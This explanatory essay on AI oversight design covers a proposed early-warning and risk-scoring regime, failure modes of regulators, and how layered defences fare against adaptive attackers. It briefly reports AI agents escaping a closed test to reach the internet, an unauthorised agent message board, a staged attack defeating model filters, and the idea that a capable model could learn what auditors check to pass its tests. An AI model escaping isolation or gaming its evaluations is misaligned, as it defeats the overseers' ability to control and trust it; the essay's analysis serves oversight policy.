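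An AI law could require a developer whose agents reach the internet from a closed test to stop every similar test, and could allow the regulator to enter the developer's offices within a day. Whether agents reached the internet is easier to verify than whether a model is "too dangerous". OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts also ties a response to a specific event, but only OpenAI enforces it. The EU can order a model off the market, but no specific event obliges it to start that process.

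### A proposed early-warning system

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts several of these banking tools to AI. The proposal includes models that developers use inside their own companies, which existing rules barely cover.

In its first layer, developers' staff, outside testers and independent researchers report to a government coordinator on dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and hidden faults in training. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity and passes them to expert groups that already have instructions for responses such as cutting off a network. It also watches for problems that affect more than one company, such as a trick that defeats two developers' safeguards, a shared weakness that neither developer could spot alone.

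The second layer sets precautions according to three scores. One estimates how much damage a model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*,

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is how independently the model can act and *R* is how many systems and people it can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. Another score adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. With the sample weights, 1,000 hours by an independent tester who sees only the model's answers count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to its internals count as 300. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Worse scores bring tighter isolation, more audits or a limit on how fast the developer can put models to use, and the requirements rise when the whole industry speeds up.

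In this formula, a perfectly isolated model scores almost zero, however capable it is. OpenAI believed that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were isolated. Mehta gives capable models a minimum value for *R*, which matters a great deal when a developer wrongly believes its agents are isolated.

Mehta admits seven ways the system could fail:

| Failure | Some of Mehta's remedies |
|---|---|
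| Developers capture the regulator | Waiting periods before officials can join them, disclosure of private meetings |
| The government misuses the reports or coerces developers | Legal limits on using the data, court review, an expiry date |
| Only large companies can afford to comply | Lighter duties and free tools for small ones |
| Developers find countries with weaker rules | Shared minimum standards, export controls |
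| Strict rules slow research or drive it underground | Cost reviews, rules for the most advanced projects only |
| Developers race to pass a milestone before rules tighten, or hide progress | Gradual increases, strong audits |
| Developers improve their scores without reducing the danger | Standard scoring tables, penalties for misreporting |

Mehta considers the last of these the most important. Banks have long chosen assumptions that make their assets look safer, and regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's own risk estimate can fall below a standard one. The problem is harder in AI, because there are no accounts to check and no central bank to rescue everybody if the precautions fail. Mehta accepts that precise-looking scores could give false assurance and wants to test the scores in exercises, but nobody has run one yet.

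Overload is missing from the list. A coordinator that receives every report is the kind of heavily loaded node whose loss did the most damage in Motter and Lai's networks. The rising requirements could add to the load, since a sudden advance would require extra audits just when auditors were busiest. The limit on how fast developers deploy models would reduce the load, so it should probably tighten before the audit rules do.

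The proposal also lacks a suitable agency to run it. Mehta suggests the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but neither can require reports of AI incidents, so the proposal would have to begin as a voluntary pilot.

### When a safeguard adds its own danger

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices make systems more complicated and so create new kinds of accident. Late in the design of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, engineers added a piece of metal as a safety feature. In 1966 it broke loose inside the reactor and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

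In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson describes an experimental aircraft that NASA flew with two versions of its control program, so that one could cover for errors in the other. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control program worked perfectly.

This objection is strong when layers share equipment or have to coordinate. The cybersecurity tests that let models loose in 2026 are an example, and a coordinator linked to every developer's security team might become another. The objection is much weaker for a layer that operates independently. A newspaper cannot stop a regulator from functioning, though it can add to the regulator's work.

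### One strong layer or several weak ones?

Several ordinary layers can protect against accidents better than one good layer. Three independent layers that each miss one problem in ten will together miss one in a thousand, while a single layer that is ten times as good will miss one in a hundred.

An attacker who can test each layer separately can get past three weak layers sooner than one strong layer. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of getting past a weak layer and a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting past the strong one, and a trick that has worked once keeps working. The attacker needs about 10 attempts per weak layer, or 30 for all three, compared with about 100 for the strong layer. If the attacker can't tell which layer stopped an attempt, a single attempt must get past all three weak layers, which takes about 1,000 tries.

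McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called *STACK* on the filters around an AI model. They developed ways past the filters in stages, then combined those methods. The combined attack got harmful answers to 71 per cent of test requests from a system that had blocked an earlier attack every time.

Those were technical filters, but a developer with something to hide could treat overseers the same way, by learning what the auditor reads and what the regulator asks. A capable model might also do this to pass its tests. Then a single agency with full access and the power to stop a model may work better than several with partial access. Surprise checks help the weaker layers because an opponent can't rehearse for them.

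Relying on a single layer is risky when nobody knows which weakness will matter. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation sequence. Three of its four safety mechanisms failed during the break-up and fall, and the fourth, a simple switch, prevented the explosion. A designer who could keep only one mechanism might well have chosen one of the three that failed. An extra layer helps less when it shares a weakness with the others, as in Japan, where the nuclear regulator had the power to shut Fukushima Daiichi but shared the operator's reasons not to.

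### Which layer to pay for first

Strengthening every layer takes more resources than strengthening the one that problems reach first. In the example with 100 problems, the developer could match the effect of doubling the second layer's capacity by finding 76 problems instead of 60. The second layer would then receive 24 and find 16, and the third would find four of the remaining eight. Finding 16 more problems at the developer would therefore do as much as giving the regulator capacity for 20 more, and the developer already has the records and the models.

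The comparison changes if the company's safety work stops altogether:

| Measure | Escapes when the developer finds 60 | Escapes when the developer finds none |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19 | 79 |
| Second layer's capacity doubled | 4 | 63 |
| Developer finds 16 more | 4 | 79 |
| Same releases spread over two years | 4 | 58 |

In the last column, spending money on the developer's staff has no effect because those staff have stopped checking. Slower releases do best there because they give both the second and third layers more time. More than half of the problems still escape, and no affordable reserve would change that much.

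It therefore makes sense to fund the first layer first, as long as outsiders can tell whether it is working. OpenAI's staff noticed the unauthorised message board about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. A rule requiring such warnings to reach someone with the power to stop the tests would have cost very little, but outsiders could not have told whether the company was following it, so some of the money has to go to people who can check.
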